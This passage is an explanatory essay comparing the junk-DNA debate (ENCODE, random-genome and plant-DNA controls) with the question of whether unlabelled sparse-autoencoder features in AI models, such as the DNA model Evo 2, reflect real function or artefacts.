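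A related argument is based on the mutation rate. Suppose each child is born with 70 new mutations, a realistic number. About 56 of them would fall in functional DNA if 80% of the genome were functional, compared with about seven if 10% were. Not every mutation in functional DNA is harmful, but Scientific American's *Friction over Function* reports that, according to mathematical models of evolution, at least 85–90% of the genome cannot be critical to health, because otherwise humans would have died out.

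Doolittle asked in *Is junk DNA bunk?* (2013) what ENCODE would find in a much larger genome. The onion genome is about five times the size of ours and the lungfish genome about 30 times, according to a *New Scientist* article quoted in *The activity of "random" DNA supports the junk DNA model* (2025), a post on the biochemist Laurence Moran's blog, Sandwalk. Some amoebae have up to 100 times as much DNA as humans, according to Eddy's *The C-value paradox, junk DNA and ENCODE* (2012).

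If ENCODE found about as many functional elements in an onion as in a person, most of the onion's extra DNA would seem to be junk. If it found five times as many, there would be three possible explanations. The onion might be more complex than a person, though nobody has a good reason to think so. It might spread the same functions over more DNA. Or ENCODE's method might count elements that do nothing for the organism.

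#### The replies

*The extent of functionality in the human genome* (Mattick and Dinger, 2013) defends ENCODE. Mattick and Dinger point out that some species have large genomes because they carry extra copies of the whole genome. They also argue that sequences controlling genes can change considerably and still work, so low conservation doesn't prove that DNA is useless. They add that the usual estimates of conservation assume that DNA derived from mobile elements has no function, which is part of what the estimates are supposed to show.

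The point about assumptions is a fair criticism of any exact percentage. The reply about genome size is weaker because Mattick and Dinger acknowledge that repeats of unknown significance also contribute to the differences, and the original question is whether such repeats do anything.

ENCODE responded in a 2014 paper, arguing that biologists should combine biochemical evidence with evolutionary evidence and with genetic experiments that alter the DNA. Moran, in Sandwalk (2014), accused the project of pretending it had never meant the stronger claim. The record partly supports both sides. Birney defined the 80% carefully from the start, but statements like Gingeras's encouraged journalists to read more into the figure.

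### The random genome

In 2012 Sean Eddy, a genomics researcher who had helped plan ENCODE, proposed making a chromosome of about 100 million random bases, putting it into cells and repeating ENCODE's experiments on it as a control. If the random DNA were as active as natural DNA, activity would be no evidence of function. If it were much less active, the difference would need an explanation, though that explanation might not be function.

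There was good reason to expect some activity from random DNA, since it would contain binding sites by chance. *Random Genome, Naked Genome* (2012), a post by the biologist Mike White on the blog The Finch and Pea, discusses CRX, a transcription factor that binds variants of the sequence CTAATCCC. A given eight-base sequence occurs by chance about once every 4⁸ = 65,536 bases. Mouse chromosome 1 has about 197 million bases, so CTAATCCC should occur about 3,000 times on each strand. Counting variants, White found between 30,000 and 150,000 possible sites on the chromosome, but CRX bound only 328 places. A random genome would also contain many possible sites, and could show whether most of those stay unbound in cells too.

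In *Finding function in the genome with a null hypothesis* (The Finch and Pea, 2013), White describes a small version of the test that he and his colleagues ran. They scrambled pieces of natural DNA and put each one next to a gene whose activity they could measure. Most of the 1,300 scrambled pieces changed the gene's activity in a repeatable way, so a repeatable effect is not enough to establish function. But the setup made effects easier to find, because the researchers had placed every piece beside a gene it could influence.

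#### Reversed DNA in yeast and mouse cells

In *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*, Camellato, Brosh and colleagues (2024) tested a much longer piece of DNA, about 101,000 bases around the human gene *HPRT1*. They reversed the order of the bases, so that ACCT, for example, became TCCA. This destroys the genetic instructions but keeps the number of each base and the pattern of repeats. They put the reversed DNA and, for comparison, the normal human version into yeast and mouse embryonic stem cells.

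In yeast, both versions were active throughout. A cell begins copying DNA into RNA at points called transcription start sites, and each version had about three times as many of these as an average stretch of the yeast genome. The researchers then chose eight of these sites, four in each version, and at each one inserted a gene that the yeast needed to survive. The yeast grew in every case, so even meaningless DNA could activate a working gene.

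In mouse cells, the normal version was active where it should be, but the reversed version was silent at both places in the genome where the team inserted it. The team detected at most four RNA fragments from it, while equally long stretches of mouse DNA without genes typically gave 10 to 30.

Reversing the DNA could have silenced it as a side effect, by adding CG pairs, which are rare in mammals and attract proteins that shut DNA down. Writing GC backwards gives CG, and the reversed piece had nearly four times as many CG pairs as the original. Camellato and colleagues therefore built a version without CG pairs. The chemical marks of shutdown disappeared, but the DNA stayed silent.

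Camellato and colleagues conclude that yeast transcribes DNA by default and mouse stem cells do not. If so, clear transcription in a mammal may well indicate function. Eddy objected that 100,000 bases are too few to show this, since transcription is patchy at that scale even in the natural human genome. Camellato and colleagues acknowledge that their piece of DNA may have been too short to contain the right cluster of binding sites by chance, and that other cell types may behave differently.

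### Plant DNA in human cells

A much larger test uses human cells that contain about 35 million bases from thale cress, a small plant. Researchers in Japan had made the cells. Brett Adey, Austen Ganley and colleagues at the University of Auckland realised that the cells could serve as a version of Eddy's control, because human cells have had no chance to evolve uses for plant DNA.

In December 2025, *New Scientist* reported that the plant DNA had about 80% as many start sites per 1,000 non-coding bases as human DNA. Moran concluded on Sandwalk that almost all the activity ENCODE detected is noise, and Graur told the magazine that the study confirmed that most of the human genome is junk.

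The researchers' own summary, published two months later, is more cautious. Ganley, Adey and colleagues (2026) report in *The levels of background transcription and splicing in the human genome* that transcription was sparser in the plant DNA than in the human DNA. The difference was greatest for RNA with a polyA tail, which cells add to many finished transcripts. They say this suggests that selection produced many of the human transcripts, and they describe human transcription as "a mix of background noise and function".

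These readings conflict less than they seem to. Cells may often start copying DNA by accident but rarely finish. If so, the sites where copying starts would be poor evidence of function, and finished RNA would be better evidence. Plant DNA is also an imperfect stand-in for random DNA. Most of its splicing happened at the plant's own introns, so human cells evidently recognize some of its signals.

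### A simulated random genome

In *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise* (Adey, Maddock and colleagues, 2026), the Auckland team also tested randomised versions of the entire human genome with Puffin-D, a neural network trained to predict human start sites from the DNA sequence.

| Version of the genome | Predicted start sites | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
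| Original | 2,258,412 | 100% |
| Reversed | 522,771 | 23% |
| Shuffled within 100-base windows, keeping pairs of neighbouring bases | 444,570 | 20% |
| Shuffled across 100,000-base stretches, keeping pairs | 17,272 | 0.8% |
| Shuffled across 100,000-base stretches, keeping only the number of each base | 101 | 0.004% |

Adey and colleagues conclude that noise cannot explain most human transcription. Their conclusion and the 80% figure support opposite sides, although both came from the same laboratory. The table also shows that the answer depends heavily on what "random" means. Reversed DNA keeps much of a real genome's local sequence patterns, while thoroughly shuffled DNA keeps almost none.

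The result depends on how well Puffin-D predicts activity in DNA unlike any it was trained on. The team checked that it predicted the reversed *HPRT1* sequences would be silent, as Camellato and colleagues had found in mouse cells. This check is useful, but a model that underestimated activity in all artificial DNA would also pass it. The plant DNA is a better test because it is active. Adey and colleagues call for more experiments with random DNA in human cells.

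### The debate in 2026

The positions have moved closer together in some respects. Marcel Dinger, who defended ENCODE in 2013, is a co-author of both Auckland studies, which find both noise and an excess that noise does not explain. Adey and colleagues suggest two explanations for the excess. Selection may have favoured certain RNAs or the act of transcription itself, which can, for example, push other proteins off the DNA. Alternatively, the most common mutations in humans may happen to create start sites.

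Even if selection explains the excess, most of the genome could still be junk. If each of the roughly 2.2 million start sites measured in one type of human cell needed 50 bases of its own, the sites would occupy about 110 million bases, less than 4% of the genome. The RNA copied from a site may be thousands of bases long, but its sequence doesn't have to matter.

In *“Dark” or “Junk”?* (Cai, 2026), a commentary on the simulation, Ganley warns that future tests may limit how much of overall transcription could be due to mutation, but will probably not settle whether any particular transcript exists because of selection. To decide whether a single stretch of DNA has a function, biologists still need the kind of evidence that explained CRISPR.

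Biologists continue to find functions for some non-coding DNA. In August 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich reported that repeated stretches of DNA act as a kind of barcode that helps chromosomes pair correctly. The study's leader, Madhav Jagannathan, said that the term "junk DNA" was no longer tenable (News.at's *Forscher entdeckten neue Funktion von "Junk-DNA"* (2026)). The finding does not refute the junk hypothesis, whose supporters have always expected some non-coding DNA to prove useful. It would substantially change the estimate of how much of the genome is functional only if a large share of the genome's repeats had such a role.

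## Whether unexplained parts of a model resemble unexplained DNA

Most SAE features in protein models match no label, and most human DNA has no known function. This resemblance suggests three claims, any of which can be accepted without the others. The first is that AI models should be studied the way biologists study organisms, because nobody designed the mechanisms of either. The second is that an unlabelled feature, like a stretch of unexplained DNA, probably does something. The third and boldest is that an unlabelled feature firing on unexplained DNA is evidence of new biology.

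### Organisms and compiled programs

In a joint account of how researchers from five organisations trace computations in language models, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath recommend studying models the way biologists study organisms. They point out that both are complex systems whose mechanisms emerge without anyone programming them, and conclude that understanding a model is more like natural science than engineering. This advice about method doesn't imply anything about how much of a model is useful.

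A stronger version adds that training shapes a model much as natural selection shapes an organism. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) writes that they used to think of circuits (groups of connected parts that perform a task together) as "units of selection" that compete to survive training. They now think this picture took for granted the hardest part, which is defining a circuit. The picture's predictions depend on the exact definition, and the obvious definitions don't seem consistent.

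Natural selection acts on a population whose members vary, whereas training usually adjusts a single network, calculating which direction to move each weight to reduce the error. Genomes have grown partly because mobile elements copied themselves into them, whether or not the organism benefited. Developers fix the number of weights before training begins, and no part of a network multiplies like this, so a major source of junk DNA has no counterpart in networks. Useless parts of a network are more likely to be leftovers, such as weights that stayed near their random starting values because changing them would have done little to reduce the error.

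In 2022 Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, proposed a rival comparison, with compiled software. A compiled program is the string of instructions that a computer runs, without the names and comments that helped its programmers. Reverse engineers work out from these instructions what the program does. Olah matches the parts as follows:

| Compiled program | Neural network |
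|---|---|
| Program file | Weights |
| Processor | The network's design |
| Memory while the program runs | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or feature |

Reverse engineers have to divide a program's memory into variables before they can work out what each one means. Olah thinks interpretability depends on the same step, and finds the idea of a program whose memory has no such divisions "terrifying". He admits that "feature" is hard to define. Defining it as a property that people can put into words excludes anything humans don't understand. He prefers to define features as the "independent units" into which a network's activity can be divided. This allows for unlabelled features, but it assumes that a network has such units.

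Programmers usually put code in a program for a reason, so a reverse engineer can reasonably assume that a puzzling block has some purpose. A biologist can't assume this about DNA, because nobody wrote it. Nobody wrote a network's weights either, so in this respect models are more like organisms than programs.

Olah's table also helps show which part of a model corresponds to DNA. The weights stay the same for every input, just as the genome stays the same in almost every cell. A feature is a pattern in the activations, which change with the input. An unlabelled feature is therefore more like an RNA that some cells make for no known reason than like a stretch of unexplained DNA. The main objection to ENCODE's 80% figure, that activity is not the same as function, applies directly to unlabelled features.

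### Whether an unlabelled feature does something

Nobody appears to have argued in print that unlabelled features probably do something because unexplained DNA does. One could base such an argument on the history of CRISPR. Biologists at first had no explanation for the repeated sequences, which turned out to matter, so by this reasoning researchers should expect features they can't name to matter too. But biologists still disagree about how much of the genome is functional. Someone who thinks most of it is junk could use the same comparison to dismiss most unlabelled features, so the comparison is more useful as a source of tests.

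Philosophers' two senses of function also apply to a model's features. A feature's causal role is whatever changes when researchers ablate it, and its selected effect is whatever training favoured it for. But because researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a model that has already been trained, an SAE feature can have a selected effect only if it corresponds to something the model itself developed.

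#### Inactive and redundant parts

At any moment, much of a model makes little difference to its output. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, the prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But they chose the weakest activations separately for each input, so a neuron switched off for one word may have been essential for another. These neurons are more like the nerve-cell genes that a liver cell carries but doesn't use than like junk DNA.

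The 92.2% also depends on what the researchers counted. Their model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and they left alone one sub-network that is always active. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons if that sub-network is included and 7.8% if it isn't. The same group tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in error. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which leaves more to explain.

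Models also contain redundant parts. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a language model get a fact wrong. Similarly, organisms often survive the loss of a gene because another gene has the same function. In both cases, removing a useful part may have no visible effect. Researchers can remove several parts at once, but there are soon too many combinations to test. A dictionary of 32,768 features, the size Goodfire used for Evo 2, has about 537 million pairs.

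Removing a part is still much more informative in a model than in a genome, because researchers can ablate a feature, measure the change in error over millions of inputs and then restore it. A mutation that makes an animal leave 0.1% fewer offspring could matter to natural selection over many generations, but few laboratory experiments would detect it.

### Random networks and random genomes

Eddy proposed the random genome to find out how much activity cells would produce from meaningless DNA. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar control on language models:

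1. Take a trained model from the Pythia family. (The team used versions with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights.) Replace every weight with a random number, keeping the average and spread of each table of weights.
2. Run ordinary text through this network and train an SAE on its activations.
3. Choose 100 features from each SAE and have a language model describe each one from examples of text where it fires.
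4. Mark some tokens in new passages. Give a language model the description and ask whether the marked tokens are ones where the feature fires.

For the largest model tested, the random networks' scores overlapped with the trained network's. An SAE can therefore produce features that seem easy to interpret even when the network has learned nothing.

Another control shows where these features come from. The researchers gave a trained network new random numbers each time a word appeared, so the same word never had the same input twice. The scores then fell almost to chance. A random network normally turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word. A feature that fires only on "watermelon" is easy to describe, even if the network hasn't learned what the word means.

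Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens made each feature fire, and found a difference that the description score did not show. In the random networks, most features responded to one token or a few. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas.

In both the random genome experiments and the Pythia test, the result depended on what "random" meant. Reversed DNA was predicted to be far more active than thoroughly shuffled DNA, and random networks that kept the average and spread of the trained weights looked more like trained networks than networks with the models' actual starting weights did. Stricter measures also showed clearer differences in both cases. Human cells began copying plant DNA quite often, but the difference from human DNA was greater for finished RNA. In the Pythia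 test, the range of tokens separated trained networks from random ones better than the description score did.

The result may not apply to every kind of model. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models tested. Heap and colleagues also cite a chess study in which SAEs extracted much more from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that text is unusual because most words are rare and closely tied to a meaning, whereas a useful chess concept may occur often.

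DNA has only four letters, all common, so a feature for one letter would hardly look like a biological concept. The closest evidence is Simon and Zou's test on the protein model ESM-2. After shuffling the model's weights, they still found features for single amino acids but none for database concepts. RumiFold's control is less relevant because it randomised only the dictionary. Training an SAE on a randomised copy of Evo 2 would be a direct test and need no laboratory work.

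### Features that change between training runs

Two laboratories that sequence the same DNA sample should get the same string of bases, apart from errors, so they can identify the same stretch even if they disagree about what it does. Two researchers who train SAEs on the same model may get different sets of features, so a feature that one finds may be missing from the other's set.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted two features as shared if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on the language model Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features. Smaller SAEs trained on a smaller model shared 42%. When they trained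 nine SAEs on that smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. Older SAEs, which penalise total activity, gave more consistent results than those that keep only the k largest activations. Unshared features were harder to describe on average, but some had very good descriptions, including one that fired on abbreviated country names in the titles of US Supreme Court cases. A convincing description therefore doesn't show that another SAE would contain the feature. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* also concludes that SAEs can behave alike without containing the same features.

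#### Why the differences may matter less than they seem

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a similar feature. The average was about 75%. Many features appeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

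The unstable features were less important than the stable ones. They fired less than half as often, and their descriptions were more likely to mention fragments of words. Removing unstable features worsened GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

The unstable features also had something in common across SAEs, because together they covered much the same region of the activation space. An invented example with three dimensions shows how this can happen:

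| SAE | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Second | (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) | (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) | (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) |

Each feature in the first SAE has a cosine similarity of at most 2/3 with any feature in the second. This is below 0.7, so the two SAEs share no features by this rule, although both sets span the same three-dimensional space. A biologist who found a pattern with one SAE might still recover it from the other, but only by combining several features.

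The stability of SAE features between training runs resembles the conservation of DNA between species. Conserved DNA is more likely to be functional, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features account for most of an SAE's performance. But testing for conservation misses functions that arose recently in one lineage, and an unstable feature may similarly be useful in the one SAE that has it. The 96 SAEs also all described the same copy of GPT-2, so their agreement shows only that the method is consistent. To find out whether a pattern reflects the data, researchers would have to retrain GPT-2 itself and look for the pattern again.

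The contrast with DNA is also less sharp than it seems. Chemistry fixes the bases, but biologists have to decide where an enhancer begins and ends. Brain activity may be a better comparison for SAE features than DNA is, because one brain cell can respond to several things at once, even though the cells are separate physical objects. Some dopamine neurons, for example, respond both to how valuable something is and to how noticeable it is. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a method related to SAEs that separates such responses, and asks of the results, "Are these really the ground-truth components/features?"

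### What the dictionary leaves out

A genome sequence includes the unexplained DNA, so biologists can see how much they have yet to explain. An SAE's features don't include everything in a model, because rebuilding the activations x as x̂ leaves a remainder, x − x̂, that belongs to no feature. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, call this remainder dark matter.

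They trained a linear map to predict the remainder from the original activations in three language models. Depending on the SAE, the map accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variation in the remainder. Some of the predictable part probably consists of features that a larger dictionary would contain. The part the map could not predict seems harder to remove. In the middle layers they examined, its size stayed about the same when the dictionary grew, provided the number of active features did not change. When they trained a new SAE on this part, the features were less interpretable than those from the predictable part.

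The remainder also affects what a model does. Engels and colleagues found that leaving out either part of it worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a single SAE usually reduced a language model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Inserting SAEs at several layers, as some studies need to do, could reduce performance further.

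Biologists may be most interested in rare patterns, which SAEs are especially likely to miss. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether four types of SAE could recover 3,200 known features, some common and many rare, from artificial activations built from those features. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three of them, including BatchTopK, the type Goodfire used on Evo 2, recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%. Real DNA models may be easier or harder than this artificial test, but a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a complete list of features.

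Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by dividing them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards research that could help safety within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of detail. He gives urgent safety problems as one reason, so the change alone is not evidence that models cannot be completely divided into interpretable parts.

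### The return to neurons

If individual neurons are meaningful, researchers may not need a dictionary to divide a model into units. Every copy of a model has the same neurons, so the units would be given in advance, as the bases are in DNA.

Cammarata estimates that in one open language model, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand another 2–4%. He argues that many neurons seem to mix unrelated things because they developed in small steps during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

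Shone and Dunlap's work at Anthropic suggests another reason why neurons can look less coherent than they are. One neuron in a Llama model fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John, and it adds the word "John" to the output. The two topics can seem unrelated if one looks only at the neuron's inputs, and an automatic description based on those inputs did not mention the name.

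The same approach could help with Evo 2's prophage feature, f/19746, which also fires on CRISPR spacers. If the feature changed the model's predictions in the same way in both places, that would suggest it has a single function, whereas unrelated changes would make a mixture of functions more likely.

Critics question how much the new findings show. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Potts considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. The group that tested 23 models plans to check the 90% figure but has not yet published a result.

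The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that people can describe many neurons usefully. Tigges and colleagues used written descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a fairly easy test, because random text is usually unrelated to the description. They also found some neurons that really do respond to a mix of unrelated things.

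SAEs and neurons may be useful in different parts of a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little superposition in neurons but thinks something like it occurs in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Researchers train many SAEs on the residual stream, and these could still be needed even if neurons are readable.

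The neuron results weaken the objection that models lack fixed units, at least for language and image models. But in the protein model ESM-2, SAE features matched known concepts more often than neurons did. A neuron's number is also meaningful only within one trained model. If developers retrain the model from a different random start, neuron 2,760 in layer 28 will probably do something else.

### Experiments that biologists cannot run on evolution

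Researchers can copy a model, alter the copy and train it again with different data. Biologists can edit a genome, but they cannot rerun billions of years of evolution without viruses. To find out what f/19746 depends on, researchers could train a DNA model without any phage genomes and see whether a similar feature still appeared. Retraining Evo 2 in full would be expensive, but they could start with a smaller model.

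Researchers also know exactly what training rewards. Evo 2 was rewarded for assigning a high probability to the next base, so if training favoured a mechanism, it did so because the mechanism helped with that prediction. Biologists have no such record of what selection favoured in each stretch of DNA. This makes the function of an unlabelled feature easier to establish than that of unexplained DNA, provided that "function" means helping the model to predict.

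A pattern may help Evo 2 predict the next base because it controls a gene, because the training data contain many related genomes, or because foreign DNA contaminated a sample. Decode-gLM, for example, traced viral sequences to errors in reference databases. An ablation could show that a feature is useful to the model in all these cases, but it would not tell a biologist which one applies.

### An unlabelled feature on unexplained DNA

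Brixi and colleagues hoped that Evo 2's features would help biologists find unexplored biological systems. But their best-known feature had a label, so when it fired on unmarked DNA it suggested something definite, a virus. The bolder claim is that a feature nobody understands, firing on DNA nobody understands, is evidence of new biology. Nobody seems to have announced a discovery on this basis, so the claim is a reconstruction of where that hope could lead. At least five explanations are possible:

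| Explanation | What it would mean | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| New biology | The DNA contains something that biologists have never described | Change the DNA and measure the effect in living cells |
| Incomplete database | Biologists know this kind of element but have not marked this example | Search other databases and published studies |
| Mixed feature | The feature responds to several unrelated things | Group the places where it fires and examine each group separately |
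| Artefact | The pattern comes from the SAE, the model's design or errors in the data | Repeat the analysis with a new SAE, a random model and cleaned data |
| Failed interpretation | The feature has a familiar meaning, but the researchers missed or misdescribed it | Predict where it will fire in new DNA, then test the prediction |

Several of these can be true at once. For instance, a feature may mix a known repeat with a real new element, in which case only part of what the feature does would be unexplained because the database is incomplete.

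Failed interpretations can be hard to notice because a feature may activate on clear examples but not on many similar texts. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested this in a language model by showing a second model texts that activated a feature, having it write ten similar ones, and counting how many of those also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that had seemed easy to interpret, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. People who compared the texts without knowing their origin judged most of the missed texts indistinguishable from the feature's original examples.

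These failures affected only about 6% of the features. However, the researchers had excluded rare features, which a biologist might care about most, and larger dictionaries did worse on average. If a DNA feature has the same fault, the places where it fires could look like a special class when they are only an arbitrary part of a familiar one.

#### How many candidates would be real

Even a fairly good test can leave mostly false discoveries if real ones are rare. Suppose a team has 1,000 unlabelled features that fire on unexplained DNA, and 5% of them, or 50, reflect new biology. The team's test passes 80% of the real candidates and 20% of the false ones. It therefore passes 40 real candidates and 190 false ones, and only 40 of the 230, or 17%, are real. In general, the share is

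share real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the proportion of real candidates at the start, s is the proportion of real ones that pass, and f is the proportion of false ones that pass. The team could try to improve the result in several ways:

| Test | Real candidates passed | False candidates passed | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Never misses a real candidate | 50 | 190 | 21% |
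| Original test, then a second equally good and independent one | 32 | 38 | 46% |
| Passes only 2% of false candidates | 40 | 19 | 68% |

Reducing false positives helps far more than detecting every real case. A second test also helps, but only if its errors are independent of the first test's. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same contaminated data could give the same wrong result, while the contamination would not affect an experiment in cells.

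All these numbers are invented, and the 5% of candidates assumed to be real is the hardest to replace with a measured figure. In the LAMBDA benchmark, about 7% of the unmarked regions that reviewers examined were likely phages. But classifiers trained to recognise phages had chosen those regions, so the rate for unlabelled features may well be lower. If only 0.5% of candidates were real, only 17% of those that passed would be real, even with the test that passes 2% of false candidates.

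A team is more likely to succeed if it chooses cases where it already understands either the feature or the DNA. Biologists explained CRISPR after finding that some of its spacers matched known viruses. Similarly, if a feature that reliably marks known prophages also activates on an unannotated stretch of DNA, a biologist has a reason to compare that stretch with viral genomes. When both are unexplained, the team doesn't know which comparison or experiment to try first.
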